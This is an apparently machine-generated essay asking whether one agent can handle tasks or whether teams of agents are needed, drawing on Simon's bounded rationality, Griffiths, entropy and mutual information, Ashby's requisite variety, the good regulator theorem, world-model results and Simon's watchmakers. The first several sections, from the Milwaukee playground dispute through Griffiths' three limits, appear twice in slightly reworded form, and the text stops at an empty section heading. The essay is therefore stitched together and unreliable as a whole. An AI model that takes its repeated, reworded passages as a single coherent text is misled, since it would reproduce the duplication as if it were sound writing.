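# Can one agent represent what it needs? The limits of single minds and the case for distributed cognition

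## What is being asked when we ask whether one agent is enough?

Some tasks need more knowledge, calculation or time than any one person has, and people usually handle them with groups, records, tools and institutions. Economists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have all asked whether the group supplies something no individual could, or only extra resources that a better-equipped individual could have used just as well. Developers now face a version of this question when they decide whether to give a job to one language model or a team of them.

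Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a dispute from 1934–35 in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, and neither seemed to be after the other's territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between physical upkeep and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adults to guide them. Textbook economics would have had them shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't do this because nobody had measured what a dollar of either activity produced, and their rough ideas about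 it were incompatible.

### Agents, representations and budgets

An agent is a system that takes in information, keeps some of it, and chooses actions toward a goal. Some older definitions, collected in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), are broader. For example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The requirement to keep information matters here because much of the dispute is about how much one agent can hold and how much is lost when it passes its knowledge to another.

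A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it and guides action. Each Milwaukee administrator had a representation of the playgrounds, and each used it to argue for a budget. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later saw the same thing in business executives who had read one written case about a company. Sales and accounting executives found a sales problem in it, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. (The data came their way by luck, and Simon himself thought the whole field badly short of such studies.)

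A method is efficient if it finishes the task within a stated budget of memory, computation, time and communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is computable, and a perfectly rational bettor would have to compute it, but doing so would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize.

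### Impossibility, inefficiency, insufficiency

Someone who says that one agent is not enough for a task may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

Impossibility is the claim that no single agent could do the task. Only a proof can establish this, and a single success refutes it. No number of failed attempts is enough, because a stronger agent might have succeeded. A proof also applies only to the kind of agent it assumes. If a mathematician proves that no agent with a ten-page notebook can do the task, an agent with a longer notebook might still be able to do it.

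Inefficiency is the claim that one agent could do the task but would need far more resources than several would. The relevant evidence is an equal-budget comparison, which gives the single agent and the team the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 260 configurations of language-model agents with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. The teams' performance ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent's, on financial reasoning that splits into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning where each step depends on the one before. So the claim can be true for one task and false for another. It also depends on which resource is counted, since a team may finish sooner than an individual but use more computing steps in total.

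Insufficiency is the claim that even a very intelligent agent lacks something other than intelligence, such as data, time, tools or other people. To test it, one should separately try giving the same agent the missing item and replacing the agent with a more intelligent one that lacks the item. If only the item helps, the problem was not a lack of intelligence. Milwaukee looks like such a case, because a more intelligent administrator would still have had no figures on what supervision achieved. But he might have thought to collect some, and the claim is hard to test because part of being intelligent is noticing what one lacks and getting it.

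The fact that one agent is not enough for a task also doesn't mean that the task needs a second agent. A good survey of playgrounds might have settled the Milwaukee budget. This distinction also matters for the popular picture of a single superintelligent machine, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), among others, criticizes.

### Bounded rationality

Simon's explanation of Milwaukee grew into a general theory. Economists of his day often assumed an agent that has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can work out which option is best. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing this agent with one whose choices are compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Simon called the idea bounded rationality.

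Its best-known mechanism is satisficing, in which the agent sets a level that counts as good enough, searches, and stops at the first option that reaches it. A homeowner who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable does not need to know every offer that might arrive. Simon also applied the idea to chess, where eight moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking for clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. This was a rough estimate from two positions, and the procedure does not guarantee that a suitable move exists or that the player will find the best one. Still, it reduced the search by about 22 orders of magnitude without a second player. Anyone who argues for a group because a problem takes too much computation should first check whether one agent with a better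 method would do.

Simon thought groups were part of the answer. In his lecture, he named several ways to make an intractable decision tractable: accept a satisfactory choice, replace a vague goal with observable subgoals, or divide the decision among specialists and coordinate them through communication and authority. He described modern organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". But when officials cannot connect the overall goal to particular actions, they judge by a nearer goal, and which one they pick depends partly on their position in the organisation. Dividing the labour made it possible for Milwaukee to run playgrounds, but it probably also helped to produce two incompatible ideas of what a playground was.

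His list of the ways people fall short of omniscience also cuts across the three claims. People do not know all their options, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. Faster calculation would help with the third problem but much less with the first two, which come from a lack of information.

### Three human limits, and which of them machines share

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) used Simon's point to explain the character of human intelligence, which he derived from three limits.

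- **Time.** A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, and often has to learn much faster than that to survive. People therefore need good inductive biases, meaning whatever a learner brings to the data that steers its conclusions.
- **Computation.** Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. Computers have found the shortest solution to every scrambled Rubik's cube, never more than 20 moves, and the answers sit in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, with a method that fits in a short booklet.
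- **Communication.** Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths traces language, teaching and the accumulation of culture to this limit.

The limits make one another worse. Short lives would matter less if people could pass on all their experience before they died, and small brains would matter less if many of them could merge.

For the limit on computation Griffiths uses a formal tool, rational metareasoning, which puts Savage's worry about π into an equation. An ordinary rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility. A metareasoner picks the computation *c* that maximises

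max<sub>a</sub> E<sub>c</sub>[utility of *a*] − cost(*c*),

where E<sub>c</sub> is the expectation the agent arrives at by running *c*. Thinking longer is worth it only while it improves the choice by more than it costs.

Artificial systems share these limits only partly. They can learn from far more data than a person could encounter in a lifetime. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to one person talking without pause for more than 5,000 years. But having a lot of data in general doesn't help where the relevant data are scarce, as in cosmology, or with a new user whose habits nobody has recorded. Machines' computation isn't limited by the size of a skull, and their builders can buy more, though every run still has a limited amount.

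Communication is the hardest of the three to judge. Griffiths argued that engineers can copy data or computational states directly from one machine to another, so machines need not be isolated from each other as people are. That is true of what a model learned in training. But for the teams of language models that engineers now build, *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) points out that one agent's working text is not accessible to the others, and that someone has to transfer it when another agent needs it. An engineer could send all of it, but then every recipient would have to read everything. So I think the barrier between machines comes from their design and the work of reading, rather than from biology as it does in humans.

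## What is being asked when we ask whether one agent is enough?

Some tasks need more knowledge, calculation or time than any one person has, and people usually handle them with groups, records, tools and institutions. Economists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have all asked what the group contributes. It may supply something that no individual could, or only extra resources that a better-equipped individual could have used just as well. Developers now face the same question when they choose whether to use one language model for a job or several together.

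Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a dispute in Milwaukee in 1934–35, when the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, and neither seemed to want the other's territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between physical upkeep and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adults to guide them. The textbook economic solution was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The two officials could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of either activity produced,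 and their own rough ideas about it were incompatible.

### Agents, representations and budgets

An agent is a system that takes in information, keeps some of it, and chooses actions toward a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) collects some older, broader definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The extra requirement of keeping information matters because much of the dispute is about how much one agent can hold in memory and how much is lost when it passes its knowledge to another.

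A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it and guides action. Each Milwaukee administrator had a representation of the playgrounds, and each used it to argue for a budget. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later saw the same thing in business executives who had read one written case about a company. Sales and accounting executives found a sales problem in it, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. (The data came their way by luck, and Simon himself thought the field badly short of such studies.)

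A method is efficient if it finishes the task within a stated amount of memory, computation, time and communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. A perfectly rational bettor would have to compute the digit, but this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

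### Impossibility, inefficiency, insufficiency

Someone who says that one agent is not enough for a task may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

Impossibility is the claim that no single agent could do the task at all. Only a proof can establish it, and one success by a single agent refutes it. Failed attempts cannot prove it, however many there are, because a stronger agent might have succeeded. A proof also covers only the kind of agent it assumes. If a mathematician shows that no agent with a ten-page notebook can do the task, an agent with a longer notebook might still be able to.

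Inefficiency is the claim that one agent could do the task, but would need far more resources than several agents would. We can test this by comparing a single agent with a team that has the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations of language-model agents with matched prompts, tools and computing budgets. Compared with the single agent, the teams' performance ranged from 80.8% better, on financial reasoning that splits into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning where each step depends on the one before. So whether the claim is true can depend on the task. It also depends on which resource we count, because a team may finish sooner than a single agent but use more computing steps in total.

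Insufficiency is the claim that even a very intelligent agent lacks something other than intelligence, such as data, time, tools or other people. To test it, one can give the same agent the missing item and, separately, try a more intelligent agent without it. If only the item helps, the first agent was not short of intelligence. Milwaukee looks like such a case, because a cleverer administrator would still have had no figures on what supervision achieved. But a cleverer administrator might have thought to collect some. The claim is hard to test because intelligence includes the ability to notice what one lacks and get it.

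Even when one agent isn't enough for a task, the task doesn't necessarily need a second agent. A good survey of playgrounds might have settled the Milwaukee budget. The same distinction matters for the popular picture of a single superintelligent machine. Critics of that picture, including Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that definitions of general intelligence rest on contested values.

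### Bounded rationality

Simon developed his Milwaukee puzzle into a general theory. Economists of his day often assumed that an agent has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can work out which is best. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose choices are compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He later called this idea bounded rationality.

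Its best-known mechanism is satisficing, in which the agent sets a level that counts as good enough, searches, and stops at the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house who has decided to accept $15,000 does not need to know every offer that might arrive. Simon also tried a version of the idea on chess, where eight moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked for clearly won positions and then checked the opponent's replies, which left fewer than 100 lines to examine. That figure is a rough estimate from two positions, and the procedure does not guarantee that a suitable move exists, but it reduces the search by about 22 orders of magnitude without adding a second agent. An argument that a group is needed to reduce computation should therefore first rule out one agent with a better method.

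Simon did think groups were part of the answer. In his lecture he names several ways to make an intractable decision tractable: accepting a satisfactory choice, replacing a vague goal with observable subgoals, or dividing the decision among specialists and coordinating them through communication and authority. He described modern organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". One side effect is that when officials cannot connect the overall goal to particular actions, they judge those actions by a nearer goal that they can connect to them, and their choice of goal depends partly on their position in the organisation. The division of labour that allowed Milwaukee to run its playgrounds probably also helped produce two incompatible ideas of what a playground was.

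His list of the ways people fall short of omniscience also bears on the three claims. People do not know all their options, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. Faster calculation would help with the consequences, but it would do much less for the other two limits, which come from a lack of information.

### Three human limits, and which of them machines share

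Thomas Griffiths (2020) took a similar idea further in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, arguing that much of the character of human intelligence comes from limits on time, computation and communication.

A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, and often has to learn much faster than that to survive. People therefore need good inductive biases, which are anything besides the data that steers a learner's conclusions. Each person also has only one brain, of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. Computers have found the shortest solution to every scrambled Rubik's cube, never more than 20 moves, and stored the answers in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. Finally, nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, which compounds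 the limit of a short life because people can't pass on all their experience before they die. Griffiths traces language, teaching and the accumulation of culture to this inability to copy what a brain contains.

For the limit on computation Griffiths uses a formal tool, rational metareasoning, which puts Savage's worry about π into an equation. An ordinary rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A metareasoner picks the computation *c* that maximises

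(expected utility of the best action, as estimated by running *c*) − cost(*c*).

Thinking longer is worth it only while it improves the choice by more than it costs.

Artificial systems share these limits unevenly. Time limits them much less than it limits people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to one person talking without pause for more than 5,000 years. But a large amount of general data helps little where the relevant data are scarce, as in cosmology or with a new user whose habits nobody has recorded. Machines' computing power isn't limited by the size of a skull, and their builders can buy more, but every run still has a budget.

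It is less clear whether limited communication constrains machines as it does people. Griffiths argued that machines need not be isolated in the way people are, because engineers can copy data or computational states directly from one machine to another. That holds for what a model learned in training. But *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) points out that in a team of language models, one agent's working text is not accessible to the others, and the system has to transfer it when they need it. An engineer could send all of it, but then every recipient would have to read everything. The limits on communication between machines therefore come from how the system is designed and how much each agent has to read, rather than from biology, as they do between people.

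### Tokens, contexts and teams

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context is the text it can see at one time. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so later steps can build on it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) calls the tokens in this reasoning "thinking tokens" and does not count prompts or final answers among them.

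A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads the history, reasons, and picks an action, such as searching a set of files for a word. The program performs the search, adds the result to the history, and calls the model again. A single-agent system is one such loop with one shared memory. Kim and colleagues stress that it remains a single agent even if it uses tools, writes a chain of thought, or reviews its own work.

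A multi-agent system has several agents with separate memories that exchange messages. Often one agent sends the next a relay message, which is a summary of its context in place of the full version. The agents can explore in parallel, but they have to compress what they know into messages, which imposes what Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax.

### Measuring what a message carries

Information theory gives a way to state that loss exactly. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. For an unknown *Y* whose possible values have probabilities *p*, it is

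H(*Y*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*Y*;*X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*),

where H(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once one knows *X*. Suppose Ann sees a fair coin land and reports the result correctly 90% of the time. Someone who hears her still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. Now suppose Ben hears only Ann and passes on her report, again with 90% accuracy. His version is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. Nobody who has only Ben's version can win back the difference by thinking harder about it.

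This is an instance of the data processing inequality, on which Tran and Kiela base their case for single agents. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that a team writes from *C*, then I(*Y*;*C*) ≥ I(*Y*;*M*). An agent with *C* could write *M* itself and continue from there, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for applying the bound in practice: both sides use the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent's reasoning does not deteriorate as its context grows.

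This also assumes that somebody holds *C* to begin with. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one, Ben sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each coin alone carries zero bits about the answer, but together they determine it. Ann and Ben can get the answer only by communicating, although a single bit from Ann to Ben is enough. One person who saw both coins would need no message.

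### Where one agent ends

All of this assumes that we can count agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the count depends on where we choose to draw an agent's boundary. A stick may count as part of the person using it or as separate, depending on the activity. In a learning program that runs on a neural network, we can treat the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best available policy. Simon made a similar point in 1955 when he wrote that an organism's "environment" may include things inside its skin, such as the limits on its speed and calculation.

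Software makes the difficulty worse. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, and ask whether the law should treat them as one agent or eighteen.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective, so that it can no longer be an objective feature of a system. The objection has some force, and Abel and colleagues concede that their own argument is philosophical and still lacks a formal proof. But comparing one agent with several requires less than a theory of agency. It requires a boundary that stays put. Draw the line around both Milwaukee administrators and the city has one agent with an internal disagreement, and "one agent is not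 enough" becomes false by definition. (Whether such a group has a mind of its own is a separate dispute.)

A workable way to distinguish several agents from one is to look for separate memories and messages between them, because an engineer can inspect both. But the same division of work can often be built either way. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. As the library grows past a threshold, the agent picks the wrong skill more and more often, more because some skills resemble one another than because of the library's size alone.

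## How much of the world must an agent represent to act well?

An agent needs enough different responses for the situations it meets, and some way of telling those situations apart. Ashby (1956) found a lower limit on the number of responses in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Ashby studied regulators, which keep something important, such as body temperature, within bounds while the surroundings change. A tortoise's shell does this passively, while a fencer without armour does it by watching the opponent and parrying, which requires knowing more than one parry.

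### Requisite variety

Ashby modeled the problem as a game on a table. The disturbance *D* determines the row. The regulator sees the row and chooses a column, its response *R*. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome *E*. Ashby assumed that if the regulator never varies its response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Under this assumption, if the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, even the best regulator allows at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

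The entropy form of this law of requisite variety is

H(*E*) ≥ H(*D*) + H(*R*|*D*) − H(*R*).

The proof starts from the joint entropy of *D* and *R*, which equals both H(*D*) + H(*R*|*D*) and H(*R*) + H(*D*|*R*). Ashby's assumption means that H(*D*|*R*) is no larger than H(*E*|*R*), which is no larger than H(*E*). The entropy of the outcome, H(*E*), is therefore at least H(*D*) + H(*R*|*D*) − H(*R*). The term H(*R*|*D*) is the randomness left in the response given the disturbance. It is zero for a regulator that always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, and the entropy of the outcome can then fall to H(*D*) − H(*R*), but no lower.

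Suppose that gusts push a boat off course by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, all equally likely, so that H(*D*) is 3 bits. The helmsman can either leave the wheel alone or steer back 4 degrees. If he steers back whenever the boat is 4 or more degrees off, it ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees off with equal probability, which is 2 bits. This is the minimum the law allows, 3 − 1 = 2, so no other rule for using these two responses can beat it. A helmsman who flips a coin does worse, because his responses vary independently of the gusts. To hold the course exactly, the helmsman would need eight responses.

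Sometimes the world itself absorbs some of the variation that a regulator would otherwise have to counter. If the hull were so heavy that gusts of 0 and 1 had the same effect, as did 2 and 3, and so on, the minimum would drop by another bit. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting a constant from the bound. He also stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how a table can be filled in, like the fact that four objects can form a square but three can't.

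The helmsman also needs information about the gust, and Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. But in this example one bit is enough, namely whether the boat is at least 4 degrees off. Ashby's law doesn't require the helmsman to have what most people would call a model of the wind.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a system with states *S*, a regulator with responses *R*, and outcomes *Z* that depend on both. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, which makes its behavior a mapping from *S* to *R*.

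The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could then give the response whose outcome is already more common overall more often. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is already optimal. So all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.

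The title claims much more than this. "Every" is too strong, because Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismissed those as "unnecessarily complex". The word "model" is a bigger problem. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator could copy the system's state to its output and still count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator sees that state perfectly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator with the same response to every state would also count. The helmsman's rule of steering back at 4 degrees is also a mapping from gusts to responses, so he would count as a model of the wind.

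The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a stronger result for a narrower case. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. This result also needs strong assumptions, which Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) tried to do without in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states for ever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what the agent senses.

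This covers every good regulator, but the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and another observer could attribute different ones. The beliefs may also be trivial, such as a single belief that never changes, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Because the beliefs can be trivial, we can learn little from the theorem about how much an agent has to represent.

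In his repair, Wentworth looks for conditions that force a regulator to store a real model, and finds them where information arrives in two parts. The regulator must keep something from the first part until the second arrives, and it has reason to store as little as possible. The second part can set any of a wide range of tasks, all of which the regulator must perform optimally. Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to its full set of probabilities for the state of the system.

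A walker who has to leave her map behind only needs to memorise a list of turns if she already knows her destination. If she will be told the destination on the way, and it could be anywhere, she has to memorise the whole map. The same applies to a message that one agent relays to another. A short instruction is enough if the sender knows what the recipient has to do, but otherwise the message has to include whatever could matter for any task the recipient might face.

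### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one in full. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability *P*, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is given goals of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, including goals that let it choose between two sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

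From the choices of such an agent, Richens and colleagues can work out *P* for every action in every state, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when *n* is 11, and about 7 when *n* is 101. This set of probabilities counts as a world model here because anyone who has it can simulate the world and plan in it.

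The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first move reveals which it has chosen. When *r* is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The switching point shows that its choices fit a probability of about 0.7, and more pulls give a finer estimate.

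They also tested a version of the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and got closer as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, although a world with 20 states is small.

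Under this result, an agent with a finite *n* need not have learned about rare events, such as a one-in-a-million side effect. The proof also covers only worlds that the agent sees in full, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it to partially observed ones. Finally, the proof recovers information from the agent's pattern of choices, which doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A representation has to guide action, so the proof doesn't establish that the agent has one.

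Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had taken the opposite side in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). According to Richens and colleagues, Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. If a robot can look at the table at any time, it doesn't need to store a description of it.

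Brooks's view is well supported when the results of an action are immediate. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching the right state on its next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. In longer tasks, the agents in the main theorem still have to learn the probabilities, even though they can observe the entire world at every step, which is all that Brooks could ask for. Observing the present state doesn't show them what would follow from an action that nobody has taken.

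A defender of Brooks could fairly reply that he rejected explicit representations, whereas the model that Richens and colleagues recover is implicit. But the agent's policy must still contain the information, so a designer who leaves out the explicit model has to give the agent enough experience to acquire an implicit one.

### An agent inside a larger world

No agent can accurately model everything in the real world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. For example, an agent with 3 bits of memory can distinguish only eight situations, so in a room with ten on-off switches it has to treat many of the 1,024 possible arrangements as the same.

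An agent can act well without representing everything in its world. If a set of switches controls one lamp, which lights when an even number of them are on, the agent needs only a single bit to track whether the lamp is lit. More generally, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that models may cover different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for the decision. Limited memory becomes a problem when more distinctions matter than the agent can store. The agent can then keep updating an approximate solution instead of looking for one fixed solution, which *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes as tracking. For example, a courier who can memorise only fifty streets learns this week's district and forgets last week's. Each new district looks to him like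 a change in the world, even though the streets are the same as before. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between taking in information and discarding it.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to think the limit is more than a shortage of memory. A video game player is outside the game and could in principle know all of it, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. A complete model of that world would have to include the agent, the model inside the agent, the model inside that model, and so on without end. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known formal ideal of an intelligent agent, avoids this problem only by being outside its environment and using unlimited computation. Critics have long said that this makes AIXI a poor guide to embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial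 Intelligence* (2025) sets out to prove that embeddedness failures do occur, mainly for one variant of AIXI.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that some underlying function produces reality and that large models will keep approximating it more closely. The two hypotheses may conflict less than they seem to, because the rules by which the world changes could be simple enough for one agent to learn even if the world's current state is far too large for any agent to store. Similarly, a chess player can know all the rules of chess without knowing the position on every board in the city.

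Adding agents helps overcome this limit to the extent that they can do different things. Suppose three crew members replace the helmsman, each with a small rudder that is either straight or turned. If the rudders correct by 4, 2 and 1 degrees, the crew has eight joint responses and can undo any gust exactly, provided that each member learns the part of the gust that concerns their own rudder. If all three rudders correct by 1 degree, the crew has only four distinct responses, and at least 1 bit of error remains. But one helmsman with an eight-position wheel would do as well as the first crew.

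A group, even counted as one larger agent, is part of the world and smaller than its environment, so the argument from embeddedness applies to it unchanged. A group does have more capacity than any one member and can observe several places at once, but it needs channels between its members. One of Ashby's exercises describes a general whose news comes through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for 8 hours a day. He receives 576,000 bits a day but can dictate only 360,000, at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours. Hiring more signallers won't make his orders more responsive. He would have to let some officers decide for themselves, which works only where their decisions don't depend much on one another.

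### Near decomposability and the two watchmakers

In Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality, single agents simplify large problems, and he thought the structure of the world often makes this easier. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as their averages.

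His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. With 10 rooms of 20 cubicles each, an agent could then track 10 temperatures instead of 200.

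Simon also argued that complex things are easier to build out of stable parts, and illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies for each watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

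If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that he takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The estimate contains a mistake, which Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, corrects in his notes for a computer science course at MIT. Adding a part takes an average of *T* = 1/0.99 attempts, and after each failure the watchmaker has to rebuild everything that came before it. If S<sub>k</sub> is the expected number of steps to assemble *k* parts, then

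S<sub>k</sub> = *T* + *T* × S<sub>k−1</sub>,

which works out at 100 × (0.99<sup>−k</sup> − 1). For Tempus, with *k* = 1,000, this is 2,316,257 steps. For Hora, with *k* = 10, it is about 10.6 steps per assembly, or 1,174 for all 111. The true ratio is therefore 1,973, about half of Simon's figure.

The size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone interrupts. If the chance of an interruption were 0.1%, the same formula would give about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus would need fewer steps, 1,000 to Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join his units together.

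The parable is good evidence for modular structure, but Hora works alone. His advantage comes entirely from the design of the watch, and it would take about 1,973 copies of Tempus to match his output. Simon's other example, a burglar opening a safe, also involves only one person. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so trying combinations blindly would take an average of 50 billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. A language model that works through a problem step by step in a single context uses modular structure in the same way.

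Modular structure does make it easier to use a team. With no interruptions, 100 workers could build Hora's smallest units all at once, and the whole watch would take 30 steps of elapsed time instead of 1,110. Saltzer points out that hierarchy helps with delegation as well as stability. His example is the internet, which then had some 450 million computers, each needing a unique name. One central office could never have named them all, so the office in charge delegated "edu" to one body, which delegated "mit" to the university, and so on down to someone who could call a machine "ginger" without checking with anyone outside his group. Several people could share this job because its parts hardly interacted.

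Many jobs cannot be divided into nearly independent parts. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are vanishingly rare among all conceivable ones, though he thought them common in nature. Saltzer's counterexample is the weather, which meteorologists model as a hierarchy because this makes the model tractable, not because it makes the model good. He adds that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Milwaukee's two playground agencies could do most of their daily work separately, but they shared a budget, and having two administrators did not weaken that connection.

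## Can several agents compute anything that one cannot?

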